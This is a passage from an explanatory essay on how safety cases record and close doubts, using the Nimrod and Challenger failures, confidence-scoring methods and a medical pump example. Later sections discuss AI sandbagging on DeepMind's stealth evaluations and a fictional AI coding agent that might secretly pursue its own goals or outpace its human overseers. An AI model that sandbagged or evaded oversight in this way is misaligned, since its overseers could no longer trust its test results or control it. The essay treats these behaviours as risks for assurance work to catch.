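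There were warnings that the grade was too low. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a duct in the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. A military Board of Inquiry, which examined the loss of XV230 before Haddon-Cave did, found that the Ministry had failed for around two decades to fully recognize the risk from fuel leaks, according to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal.

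The shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" rested on its 30 years of successful flying. A long record without a fire is some evidence that fires are rare, but the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so the first 20 years of flying couldn't show whether that equipment was safe next to the duct. The assumption also discouraged people from looking for evidence against it, because if the aircraft was already safe, the safety case was only paperwork and H73's status hardly mattered.

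The Nimrod's managers had dismissed an earlier doubt in much the same way. In 1998 an airworthiness review warned that staff shortages and growing demands threatened safety. Officials dismissed the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". This was an opinion about the people who had raised the concerns, and it did not address whether the fleet had enough staff. Haddon-Cave heard many of the same complaints at a Nimrod base ten years later.

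### An independent adviser who hadn't read the reports

QinetiQ should have made the closures more trustworthy by checking whether BAE Systems had sentenced the risks appropriately and included evidence that it had reduced them. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ checked neither. It sent someone who hadn't been properly briefed to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

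QinetiQ's signature was therefore worse than none, because the project team could take it as a sign that a second organization had examined the case, when both had relied on the same presentation by BAE Systems. QinetiQ had also never clarified its role, and the project team had failed to appoint an Independent Safety Advisor properly, so each organization could assume that another was doing the checking.

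Haddon-Cave blamed named individuals but also held the Ministry of Defence partly responsible. The part of the Ministry that supported the aircraft had a target to cut its costs by 20% in five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were increasing demands on the fleet. The Ministry had also removed a level of senior airworthiness oversight, and Baber said he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them. He still concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

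### What a reader could have noticed

The two programmes closed doubts on similar grounds. Few of their decisions fit neatly into one type, so the table lists the main basis for each.

| Decision | Main basis | Warning sign for a careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion is "not a constraint" (March 1984) | A calculation and a test that didn't cover a seal that failed to close | A gap of 0.005 inch between the calculated maximum and the test |
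| NASA keeps flying during the formal review (April 1984 to August 1985) | Deferral | A deadline of 30 May 1984 and no full answer |
| Waivers of the launch constraint (from July 1985) | Judgement that the damage was within experience | The same problem before every flight, with no redesign |
| O-ring problem closed (23 January 1986) | The contractor's assertion, which staff entered by mistake | References to the contractor's papers and none to a repaired joint |
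| Nimrod handover (2004) | BAE Systems' assertion that the work was complete, with "further work" deferred | 40% of hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" |
| H73 sentenced as "Tolerable" | Judgement that a fire was improbable | A status that had changed from "Open" and "Unclassified" |

Noticing most of these signs required very little engineering knowledge. Anyone could have counted the Nimrod's open hazards or seen that Thiokol had missed a deadline by more than a year. A reader of Marshall's records could have compared the calculated limit of 0.090 inch with the 0.171 inch that Thiokol measured in June 1985, and asked why the limit still applied to the field joints.

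Other weaknesses were harder to see from the records alone. Coates, Miller and Boisjoly put their objections in memos, so someone who saw only the tracking system might have thought the engineers agreed. The briefings for senior managers left out even more, including the effect of cold. On the Nimrod, the people who signed off the work had the incriminating reports but didn't read them, so an extra field in the hazard log giving the reasons for each status probably wouldn't have helped.

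This is why it matters that a log preserves its history. In its current guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, the UK Ministry of Defence asks teams to mark hazards as closed and never to delete them. Someone who saw only the word "Tolerable" against H73 would have assumed that engineers had assessed the fire risk and found it acceptable. The earlier entry would have shown that BAE Systems had left the hazard open and unclassified, so the obvious question was what anyone had learned about the duct since.

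## Does a high count of closed doubts show that a system is safe?

A high count of closed doubts is weak evidence that a system is safe, because it depends on which doubts people wrote down and what they accepted as an answer. The people who signed off the Nimrod's safety case hadn't read the reports behind it, and even a diligent manager can't read every entry in a large assurance case. Managers therefore rely on summaries, and the simplest is the number of recorded doubts that the engineers have closed.

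### What "24 out of 25" means

Goodenough and colleagues write i|n when i of the n recorded doubts have been eliminated, as in the 4|6 for the keypad. They call n|n "total confidence", but it only means that no doubts are left on the list, so a team can reach it by recording one doubt and closing it. A count of 0|n means that nobody has eliminated any of the doubts yet, not that the claim is false.

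A count of 2|4, meaning two of four doubts closed, isn't the same as 1|2, because it leaves two doubts open instead of one. Counts from different arguments aren't comparable either. Goodenough and colleagues showed this in their 2012 report with a program made of four blocks of code. They were looking for errors that make a block fail every time it runs. One successful test ran through three of the blocks and so eliminated three of the four doubts, or 3|4. But there are only two routes through the program, and the test followed one of them, so an engineer who listed one doubt per route would report 1|2 for the same test.

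The count shows the progress made by testing much more clearly than a probability does. Suppose each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an error. Before any testing, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of them. The test raises this only to 99.9%, but it raises the count from 0|4 to 3|4.

The count is misleading when somebody reads it as a score. Suppose the pump company has recorded five doubts and closed four of them, so the count is 4|5. The open doubt is that nobody has tested partial blockages. An engineer then adds 20 trivial doubts, such as whether the test report gives the right serial number, and closes them all. The count is now 24|25. A manager who treats these counts as percentages sees an improvement from 80% to 96%, but the company knows no more about partial blockages than before.

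Goodenough and colleagues wouldn't read the count this way, since they care mostly about the doubts that remain. In 2012 they acknowledged that the count should reflect how likely or important each doubt is, and left this for later work. But examining the remaining doubts helps only if the team closed the others properly. If somebody closes the last doubt with "senior engineers consider partial blockages covered", the count becomes 25|25 and no doubts remain to examine.

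### Adding up the doubts

Probabilities can reflect how strong a rebuttal is. The "sum of doubts" calculation in Assurance 2.0 applies the addition in Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for residual doubts to the whole case. The doubt in a claim is the probability that it is false, and the doubt in the top claim is at most the sum of the doubts in all the evidence and assumptions. The actual doubt may be lower, because the sum double-counts situations where two parts are wrong at once.

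Suppose the pump's case has ten parts, and the engineers assign a doubt of 0.01 to each, for a total of 0.10. A reviewer then notices that three of the parts rest on weak rebuttals (an assertion, an expert's say-so and a promised test) and thinks each deserves 0.20. The total rises to 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.67, so the guaranteed minimum confidence falls from 90% to 33%, while the count of closed doubts stays at 10 out of 10.

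The 0.67 is a worst case. If the ten parts are independent, the doubt is 1 − 0.99⁷ × 0.80³ ≈ 0.52, which is still far too high for a medical device. Both figures depend on someone noticing the weak rebuttals. The engineers who wrote them would probably have left the doubt at 0.01 for all ten parts.

The calculation also gives implausible results for large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument in which every claim depends on four parts, and each of those on four more, for four levels, which makes 256 parts at the bottom. Even with 99% confidence in each of these parts, confidence in the top claim is below 8% if the parts are independent, and the sum of doubts reaches its maximum of 1. Modern airliners are very safe, but they would look very dangerous by this standard. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the gap partly by redundancy, since an airliner's systems can tolerate many faults.

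They reply that the figures are for guiding effort, not for deciding whether to accept a system. Rushby's slides on *Confidence Measures* list uses such as keeping track of the weak and strong parts of an argument, and state that probabilistic doubt "is not used for overall decisions". People are supposed to make those decisions by looking at the case as a whole. Guiding effort is a sensible use of the 0.67, because three rebuttals account for 0.60 of it, so the team knows where to work. However, the software can also color each claim red, amber or green by thresholds that users choose, and a busy manager may well take green as permission to launch.

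Bloomfield and Rushby have since changed their minds about the formula. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend it for general use, because it is too conservative and mostly ignores how the argument works. Their new method uses different formulas depending on how the parts relate:

- **Independent lines of evidence for the same claim:** multiply the doubts. If testing leaves a doubt of 5% and an automated analysis of the code leaves 10%, the combined doubt is 0.5%.
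- **Parts that cover separate hazards:** take an average of the confidence in each, weighted by its share of the risk.
- **Stages that must all succeed in turn:** multiply the confidence in each stage, given that the earlier ones worked. Barrett and colleagues' plan for detecting a cyberattack and taking the AI model offline is of this type. The sum of doubts gives it no confidence at all, while the new method gives about 22%.

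This is more realistic, but the result depends heavily on the formula. For three parts with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas give results from 55% to 99.7%. The highest figure is for independent lines of evidence, so a team that wants a good result has a reason to call its evidence independent. But the method requires a separate claim that the evidence is independent, and if people are only 90% confident of that, the overall result can't exceed 90%. Three rebuttals that depend on the same 200 pump tests, for example, wouldn't be independent.

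### Testing the methods on awkward cases

Researchers have proposed many other ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and published the study in *Safety Science* in 2017. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used theories that represent uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Neither i|n nor the sum of doubts was among the 12.

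Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's published example. They then changed the example to see whether the technique would produce an implausible answer. Nine of the 12 techniques did. Two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the last one's example wasn't suitable for this test.

In six techniques, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or bad evidence for others. One test case had 21 hazards and scored 0.801 for how well the evidence supported the safety claim. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with almost worthless evidence, the score fell only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument as acceptable.

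They next merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped to 0.079, and the argument became unacceptable. A team could do the reverse and turn a failing case into a passing one by splitting one hazard into 19. This would work the same way as adding 20 trivial doubts to the pump's record. Three of the 12 techniques were sensitive to this kind of change.

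Another technique started with 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete and calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only to 86.4%. Someone using this technique could be almost certain that the engineers had missed hazards and still conclude that the system was probably safe.

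A counterexample proves that a technique can go wrong, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still be better than the alternatives, and they don't dispute the underlying probability theory. But they argue that its proposers have to demonstrate that it is better. Only two of the 12 techniques came with any empirical assessment. One was an experiment with 31 master's students that used the same data to tune and test the technique. The other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, but nobody checked whether it did.

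Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is "no plausible justification" for relying on these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. They also warn that people may trust a number more than an equally uncertain judgement expressed in words. Before people trust a technique, it should at least give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and the systems it rates highly should have fewer accidents. The second condition would be hard to test, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

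Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these techniques fail because they try to measure confidence and check the soundness of the argument at the same time. Assurance 2.0 checks soundness first and calculates confidence only for arguments that pass, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that their new method withstands the counterexamples. This should help when a reviewer spots that the evidence for a hazard is worthless. It helps less with a weak rebuttal that nobody has challenged, because such a rebuttal passes the soundness check.

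### Using words instead of probabilities

Simon Diemert and Jens Weber created the language *Certus* partly in response to problems like these. Its users express their belief in words. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes nine suggested levels, from "reject" (the claim is surely false) to "certain" (the claim is surely true). Each level is a fuzzy set, so a degree of belief can partly belong to it, much as a person can be somewhat tall.

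Words avoid the false precision of a figure like 0.765, but they can be ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the American invasion of the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The fuzzy sets reduce this problem by defining each word, though two engineers could still disagree about whether to rate a rebuttal "high" or "low".

In *Certus*, anyone can inspect the rules that a team uses to combine beliefs. One ready-made rule, #MIN, gives a claim the lowest belief among the parts below it. If the pump team has "low" belief in its answer about partial blockages, the claim above also gets "low", even if the team has strong answers to 20 trivial doubts. Another rule, #FUSE, takes roughly the average, so strong answers to trivial doubts could hide the weak one. *Certus* therefore doesn't prevent the masking that Graydon and Holloway found, but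 a reviewer can ask why the team chose its rule.

Graydon and Holloway also complained that few proposals explained how to turn a confidence figure into a decision. Diemert lists a step for setting deployment criteria before the steps for assessing the evidence, so a team that follows this order can't lower its standard after seeing the result. Diemert tested how stable and sensitive the calculations in the *Certus* language are and whether they work for large arguments, and applied the language in a case study. These tests can't show that systems rated highly in *Certus* have fewer accidents.

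### Defeater hacking

Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for creating an "illusion of robustness" by strategically omitting, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters. A team can leave out hard doubts, add easy ones or give a doubt the wrong status.

Suppose again that the pump team has five doubts, and assigns 0.01 to each of the four it has answered well and 0.50 to partial blockages. (Bloomfield and Rushby would want the team to resolve the open doubt before calculating anything, but the figures are useful for comparison.)

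| What the team does about partial blockages | Doubts closed | Sum of doubts | Average doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the doubt open and on the record | 4 of 5 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Leaves the doubt out | 4 of 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Keeps it open but adds 20 easy doubts at 0.01 each | 24 of 25 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Marks it as closed without a real answer, at 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Adding easy doubts improves the count and the average but makes the sum worse. This is an advantage of the sum, but it also means that a team that honestly looks for more doubts gets a worse figure than one that stops looking early. The other two tactics improve all three summaries. They also take the doubt about partial blockages off the list of remaining doubts, so following Goodenough and colleagues' advice to concentrate on that list would not lead a team back to it.

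A team could produce the same record without meaning to mislead anyone, although the word "strategically" suggests dishonesty. Easy doubts take less time to close, so a team under pressure may close them first and run out of time for the rest. Gohar and colleagues warn that people may concentrate on low-impact issues and overlook systemic ones, until the exercise is only about compliance. They also found doubts in the literature too vague to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work". Such doubts are easy to close with equally vague answers.

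A low count of closed doubts is stronger evidence of unfinished work than a high count is of safety. The Nimrod's many open hazards were a clear sign that work was unfinished, and classifying the fire hazard as "Tolerable" raised the count of closed hazards without reducing the danger.

### A more informative summary

A better summary would separate the doubts by how serious they are and by what the team relied on to close them. For the pump, the same 24|25 might break down like this:

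| Status and grounds | Serious doubts | Minor doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed with test results | 2 | 14 |
| Closed on an expert's opinion | 1 | 6 |
| Closed on a promise of later work | 1 | 0 |
| Open | 1 | 0 |

The company has closed 96% of its doubts, but it has test results for only two of the five serious ones. A manager could quickly see this and ask about the other three. The opinions on minor doubts may be adequate, and testing all of them could waste time that the team needs for partial blockages.

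The team could still manipulate this table by calling a serious doubt minor or describing an opinion as a test result, so the summary should also state each serious doubt in a sentence, with the answer beside it. Five doubts would fit on a page, and "partial blockages: covered, according to senior engineers" looks much weaker written out than counted as one of 24 closures. Minor doubts still need a limit on their total, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

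A summary of the record can't reveal doubts that nobody recorded. Finding them requires comparing the list with a source that the team didn't write for the purpose. Gohar and colleagues suggest using software to extract doubts from system logs and failure histories. For instance, if hospitals had reported silent alarms on an earlier model of the pump and the list didn't mention partial blockages, the company would know that its count was missing at least one serious doubt.

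## What must a rebuttal show before a doubt is closed?

A manager who reads "partial blockages: covered, according to senior engineers" will probably want a better answer, but safety engineers have no agreed checklist for deciding when an answer is good enough. Assurance 2.0 comes closest, because it sets one standard for refuting a doubt and another for accepting a doubt that nobody can refute.

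### Refuting a doubt

In Assurance 2.0, engineers need a sound subcase to refute a doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument sound if human assessors are satisfied with the justification for every step and the strength of the evidence, and consider any remaining doubts negligible.

The case as a whole must also be indefeasible, and one way to test this is to imagine news that might change the decision. Suppose the pump engineers run their 50 partial-blockage tests with water, and the alarm sounds every time. A nurse then mentions that many of her patients receive a much thicker drug. If a thicker fluid might change how pressure builds up in the line, her remark could change the decision to sell the pump, so the engineers haven't finished. Learning that her hospital keeps its pumps in a different cupboard wouldn't affect the decision.

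If a doubt is true, a reader should be able to see what the engineers changed in response. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) expects a case to gain claims and evidence as its authors address defeaters. If a team marks a true doubt as "addressed" but adds nothing else to the case, the reader should ask what the team did.

It is less clear how confident a team should be in a claim after refuting a doubt about it. The pump engineers may have been 90% confident in the alarm before the reviewer raised her doubt. After refuting it, they could return to 90%, or they could become more confident than before because the claim has survived a challenge. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper on frontier AI leaves this question open. A team that becomes more confident after each rebuttal has a reason to raise easy doubts and refute them, so returning to the original level of confidence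 seems safer unless the rebuttal brought in new evidence.

### Accepting a doubt that remains

Some doubts will remain after any investigation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults at once. Experience may suggest that two is enough, but nobody can prove that a third fault will never occur. The team writing the case may accept such a doubt as residual if they justify in writing why its risk (likelihood multiplied by harm) is tolerable.

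The severity rating then determines whether the doubt may stay in the finished case.

| Rating | Meaning | Example | May it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | The doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern. | The pump may stay silent when a line is partly blocked. | No |
| Minor | The doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed it together. | A program that checks code gives a warning, and a person decides that it is a false alarm. | Only if the total risk is manageable |
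| Negligible | Even many such doubts together stay below the threshold. | The same program complains about the style of the code. | Yes |

Minor doubts add up quickly. Suppose each dismissed warning has an independent 2% chance of being a real fault. With ten such warnings, the chance of at least one real fault is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%. With a hundred, it is about 87%. A team that examined each dismissal separately could approve all hundred without noticing the combined risk.

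Some doubts can't be accepted just because the estimated risk is low. If people suspect that a step in the argument is wrong, so that the claims below it don't support the claim above, Bloomfield and Rushby require them to investigate and eliminate the doubt. The pump reviewer's objection is of this type, so a manager can't accept it as a residual doubt by estimating that partial blockages are rare.

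The threshold is the weak point in this scheme. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts set it and assess the risks as well as they can, but they admit that some risks are very hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 doesn't supply a method for assessing the risks. They also propose an extra category of residual doubt for frontier AI, covering outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer can't control.

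Even a rough assessment of the risks is better than none, because outsiders can't challenge a judgement without knowing the reasons for it. *Lessons from External Review*, the 2026 study of Google DeepMind's safety case, reports that the company listed several doubts about its own argument but expected the argument to hold for the near future. The external reviewers inferred that the company considered the doubts acceptable, but they found no estimate of the risks and no explanation of why anyone should accept them.

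Teams may also want to record that a doubt is weak but can't be ruled out. The language *Certus* lets them do this by assigning low confidence to the defeater. This would suit a pump engineer who has good theoretical reasons to expect the alarm to work but hasn't tested it.

### Would the evidence look different if the doubt were true?

Evidence can support a claim without bearing on the part of it that somebody doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a playing card. Learning that the card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red. But it gives no information about the card's colour, because half the aces are black. In the same way, the pump's 200 original tests make it more likely that the alarm detects both complete and partial blockages, but only because they support the part about complete ones. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require evidence for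 each part of a claim.

They also recommend asking how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its opposite. One way to measure this comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing while they were breaking codes in the Second World War:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here C is the claim and E is the evidence. P(E | C) is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence doesn't help decide whether the claim is true. The measure is positive when the evidence favours the claim and negative when the evidence counts against it.

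For the pump, let C be the claim that the alarm detects partial blockages, and let E be the fact that the pump passed all its tests. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are to base 10.

| Tests | Chance of passing if the alarm detects partial blockages | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Ratio | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tests without partial blockages | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
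| 50 tests with partial blockages | 0.99 | 0.05 | 19.8 | 1.30 |

A pump with a working alarm would very probably pass either set of tests, so an engineer who thinks only about working alarms will find them equally convincing. She will see the difference if she considers a pump whose alarm misses partial blockages. That pump would almost certainly pass the original tests too, because they included no partial blockages.

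The ratio also shows how much the evidence should change someone's mind. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by the ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. An engineer who was 50% confident in the alarm should be 51% confident after the original tests and 95% confident after the new ones. A sceptic who was only 10% confident would reach 69% after the new tests. Strong evidence can therefore leave a lot of doubt if the claim was unlikely to begin with.

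The figure of 0.05 depends on how bad the fault is. If the alarm misses 6% of partial blockages and the tests are independent, the alarm has about a 5% chance of passing all 50 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it misses only 1%, that chance rises to about 61%, and the ratio falls from 19.8 to 1.6. The engineers would need about 300 tests to bring the chance back down to 5%. A good rebuttal should therefore specify what the tests could have detected. For example, "50 tests, enough to reveal an alarm that misses at least one partial blockage in 16" is much more informative than "50 tests, all passed".

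More tests of the same type soon stop helping. If E₁ is the evidence the engineers already have and E₂ is new evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby show that:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises confidence in the claim. Suppose after 200 successes with complete blockages, the engineers are 99% sure that the pump would pass 200 more. The top of the fraction on the right can't exceed 1, so the factor can't exceed 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Confidence of 80% could rise to at most 81%. To raise it further, the engineers need a result they can't already predict.

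### Can people use the measure in practice?

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer teams to estimate these probabilities but don't require it. At a minimum, they want the written justification to consider how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its alternatives. They also describe other measures, such as the difference between confidence in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. For recorded doubts, Good's version has the advantage of making people imagine that the claim is false, which someone writing a safety case may not otherwise do.

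Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how strong the evidence has to be, presumably because it depends on how dangerous the system is. A ratio of 19.8 might be enough for a pump that nurses watch closely but not for one that runs unattended overnight.

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried a version of the method on real evidence from DeepMind's tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could act stealthily and whether it understood its own situation well enough to exploit it. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective. The tests also overlapped, so treating them as independent would have counted some of the evidence twice.

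The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. The safety case needed the stronger claim that the model lacked the stealth that would matter in actual use, and they found only weak support for that. The pump's original tests have the same weakness, since they are good evidence only about the conditions the engineers tested. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. A model that was hiding its stealth would fail the tests too, so P(E | not C) could be high.

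The two reviewers who did this work valued it because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but reported that the outputs were "not directly useful". This suggests that the measure is most useful as a question to ask about a rebuttal. NASA's managers could have seen, without calculating the measure, that the laboratory test they relied on in March 1984 would have given the same result whether or not the seals in a real joint closed in time.

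### What Defeater Cards record

A sound answer to a doubt is of little use to later readers if they can't tell what it was. Gohar and colleagues try to solve this problem with Defeater Cards, a standard form for recording doubts. They surveyed 46 papers, which they found by searching four databases, following citations from influential papers, and adding some work on documenting AI systems and software. Two researchers independently labelled the problems and good practices in the papers, then settled their differences. The team drew 16 criteria from the results and its own experience of building safety cases, and arranged the card around the questions who, what, when, where, why and how.

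Many of the criteria concern where a doubt came from and what it affects. Seven bear on closure. The card should record:

- why the team dismissed the doubt, if it did
- the limits of the solution and the conditions under which it works
- what would make the team look at the doubt again
- the risk that remains
- how reliable the solution and its evidence are
- the exchange of challenges and replies, including rejected arguments
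- the status of the doubt across successive reviews

A team could meet all seven criteria and still have a bad answer. But a reader can tell what to ask next from the entry "reliability of the evidence: unknown", and can't from the word "closed".

One of the two published examples concerns a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, for instance because of radar clutter, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The solution on the card is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This should help with glare but not with radar clutter, so it covers only part of the doubt. The card also records that the solution isn't available on every drone and that the drone could still miss an aircraft. Gohar and colleagues sensibly leave this doubt "open".

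The other example is a DNA circuit meant to respond to the order in which chemical inputs arrive. In laboratory tests, its timing drifted when the delay between inputs exceeded 20 minutes. The researchers adjusted the strands and concentrations, then retested the circuit with delays of 10 to 30 minutes and found the timing within 5% of their prediction. This is good evidence by Good's standard, because the retest included the delays that had caused trouble. The card's status is "mitigated", but it also records that the solution doesn't deal with long-term storage and that the circuit is still sensitive to temperature. Anyone who wanted to use the circuit outside a laboratory would know that the doubt wasn't fully closed for that purpose.

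Gohar and colleagues have published 12 more cards, covering seven systems. They haven't yet run user studies, so it is unknown whether the cards lead to better answers or only longer ones. The criteria come from researchers' recommendations, and the team didn't measure which missing entries had caused doubts to be mishandled.

### Five questions for a rebuttal

The following test combines the standards above. No single source proposes it, and nobody has tried it on a large safety case. The last column shows how it applies to the answer "we ran 50 tests with partial blockages, and the alarm sounded every time".

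| Question | Main source | Answer for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer meet the doubt as stated? | Bloomfield and Rushby, on evidence for every part of a claim | Yes. The reviewer objected that there were no such tests. |
| Would the answer be different if the doubt were true? | Good's measure | Yes, if the fault is serious. An alarm that missed 6% of partial blockages would probably have failed. |
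| What does the answer rest on? | Bloomfield and Rushby, on soundness | Test results that other engineers can inspect and repeat. |
| What remains? | Bloomfield and Rushby, on residual doubts | Rarer faults, and thick drugs if the engineers used only water. |
| What would reopen the doubt? | Gohar and colleagues, on re-evaluation | A new sensor, a new type of line or a report of a silent alarm. |

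A rebuttal that fails the first or second question hasn't refuted the doubt, even if it passes the others. "Senior engineers consider partial blockages covered" fails the second, because tired or overconfident engineers might write the same sentence about a faulty pump. If the engineers explain their reasoning, a reviewer can use the third question to find the evidence behind it. A promise of later work also fails the second, because a team can schedule the same test whether or not the alarm works.

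The answer to the fourth question often determines which label the doubt should get. The team can call the doubt refuted if the remaining risk is negligible. The doubt is residual if that risk is tolerable and still open if it is significant.

### A doubt about an AI coding agent

A safety case in Barrett and colleagues' 2026 paper on understanding in frontier AI decisions is a good example for trying out the test. It is for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people, and it has to address the risk that the company's AI coding agent secretly pursues its own goals.

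One branch of the case borrows DeepMind's argument that the model isn't capable of this, partly because it lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans. One of the 18 doubts Barrett and colleagues list is that an AI might use strategies no human would think of, so comparing it with humans could understate the danger. They have no better threshold. They record the doubt as open for this branch, but describe its severity as "mitigated at case level" because the case now relies mainly on other safeguards. These are broadly checks on the agent's code before the company accepts it, and physical limits on the robots that don't depend on the code.

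The safeguards are supposed to make the comparison with humans unnecessary. They don't show whether it is fair, so they don't answer the doubt as stated. Removing the need for a disputed claim is a legitimate way to deal with a doubt, and Barrett and colleagues do it well elsewhere in the case. They withdrew an assumption that human oversight works as well on an AI as on employees, on the principle that "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case", so four doubts about whether the agent could outwit human reviewers no longer applied. But they haven't yet removed the branch about the model's abilities, although they acknowledge that it is flawed and intend to delete it. The unfair comparison will contribute to confidence in the case for as long as that branch does.

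The second question is harder. RobotCorp could test its checks by giving them harmful code and counting how much they catch. If people design that code, it might not include strategies that no human would think of, and the results could look good even if the doubt were true. The doubt could therefore also apply to the new branch of the argument. The physical limits are less vulnerable to it, provided they work whatever the code tells the robot to do.

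Barrett and colleagues state that the evidence for the new safeguards has yet to be gathered, so they couldn't assess its strength. Several doubts about the safeguards also remain unresolved. For example, the agent might act faster than the people overseeing it can respond, and several checks might fail for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues rate both doubts as high in severity, and they consider the case too immature for an assessment of residual doubts.

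The case is strongest on the last question. RobotCorp must repeat its validation after any change to the model, the software around it or its permissions, and the agent may only propose code until that validation is complete. RobotCorp should also reopen the doubt if another company reports that the same model has used a strategy nobody foresaw.

Calling this doubt "mitigated at case level" is therefore premature. It would be more accurate to say the planned safeguards may make it unimportant if they work. Barrett and colleagues might not disagree, since they use the case only to decide whether RobotCorp should fund further work, not to argue that the agent is safe to use now. But someone summarizing the case could copy "mitigated" and leave out the "open" beside it.

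### Can't someone doubt every rebuttal?

If the engineers answer a doubt with 50 tests that use a clamp to simulate a blockage, a critic can doubt that the clamp was realistic. If they show that it matched blockages in real hospitals, the critic can doubt that those hospitals were typical. Every answer makes a new claim that can also be doubted, so if a rebuttal had to be beyond doubt, the engineers could never close a doubt.

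Methods based on doubt need a point at which to stop. Eliminative argumentation marks this point with special symbols, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) calls "argument terminators". The symbol "Is OK" on an inference means that the premise and the conclusion are logically equivalent, which leaves no gap to doubt. Stopping there is very safe, but few inferences about real pumps will ever meet that standard. The looser "OK" on a piece of evidence means only that the case's authors accept it.

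Assurance 2.0 uses indefeasibility as its stopping rule, so the critic can continue as long as she has a credible doubt that could change the decision. She may begin with a vague suspicion, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to become more specific as people investigate it. "The hospitals might not be typical" is worth pursuing if she can name a type of ward where lines become blocked in a different way. If she says only that any evidence might be wrong, the engineers have nothing to investigate, and the same objection would apply to every machine.

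This answers the objection in principle, though someone still has to decide which doubts are credible. People who already believed the Nimrod was safe would have dismissed many good doubts. Recording where the team stopped and why lets a later reader disagree with that decision. The need to stop somewhere doesn't justify stopping at the first reply, such as an opinion without reasons.

### Does this cost too much?

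Careful work on doubts takes a lot of time. The external review of DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total, and this was enough for only one round of comments. Gohar and colleagues also concede that complete documentation takes significant time, and advise teams to focus on the most important information.

However, the five questions don't require a full subcase for every doubt. If the doubt is about the serial number in a test report, someone can answer all five in a minute by looking at the pump. Bloomfield and Rushby allow less effort and lower confidence for less critical systems, as many engineering standards do. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no standard of this kind, so developers must decide how much work is enough. They think it may be clear that the most dangerous systems always need the maximum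 amount of work.

A team with limited time still has to choose which doubts to address first. Barrett and colleagues' ranking by impact, likelihood and effort is a reasonable guide, though likelihood may not help much. When Barrett and colleagues asked their panel of language models how likely eight doubts about a cyberattack safety case were to be true, seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs of the panel typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points, so the order of those seven is not very reliable. The team would have to rank those doubts mostly by how much each could damage the argument and how hard it would be to resolve.

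The most useful evidence isn't always the most expensive. Thiokol needed only a simple test with metal plates to learn how cold affected its O-rings. The pump engineers could run 50 tests with a half-closed clamp for far less than the cost of a recall.

A tight budget is not evidence that the alarm detects partial blockages, though it may explain why nobody tested them. A team that can't afford to investigate a doubt can leave it open, or accept it as residual if the risk is low enough. Either decision takes a few sentences to record.

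## Who should check that doubts were properly closed?

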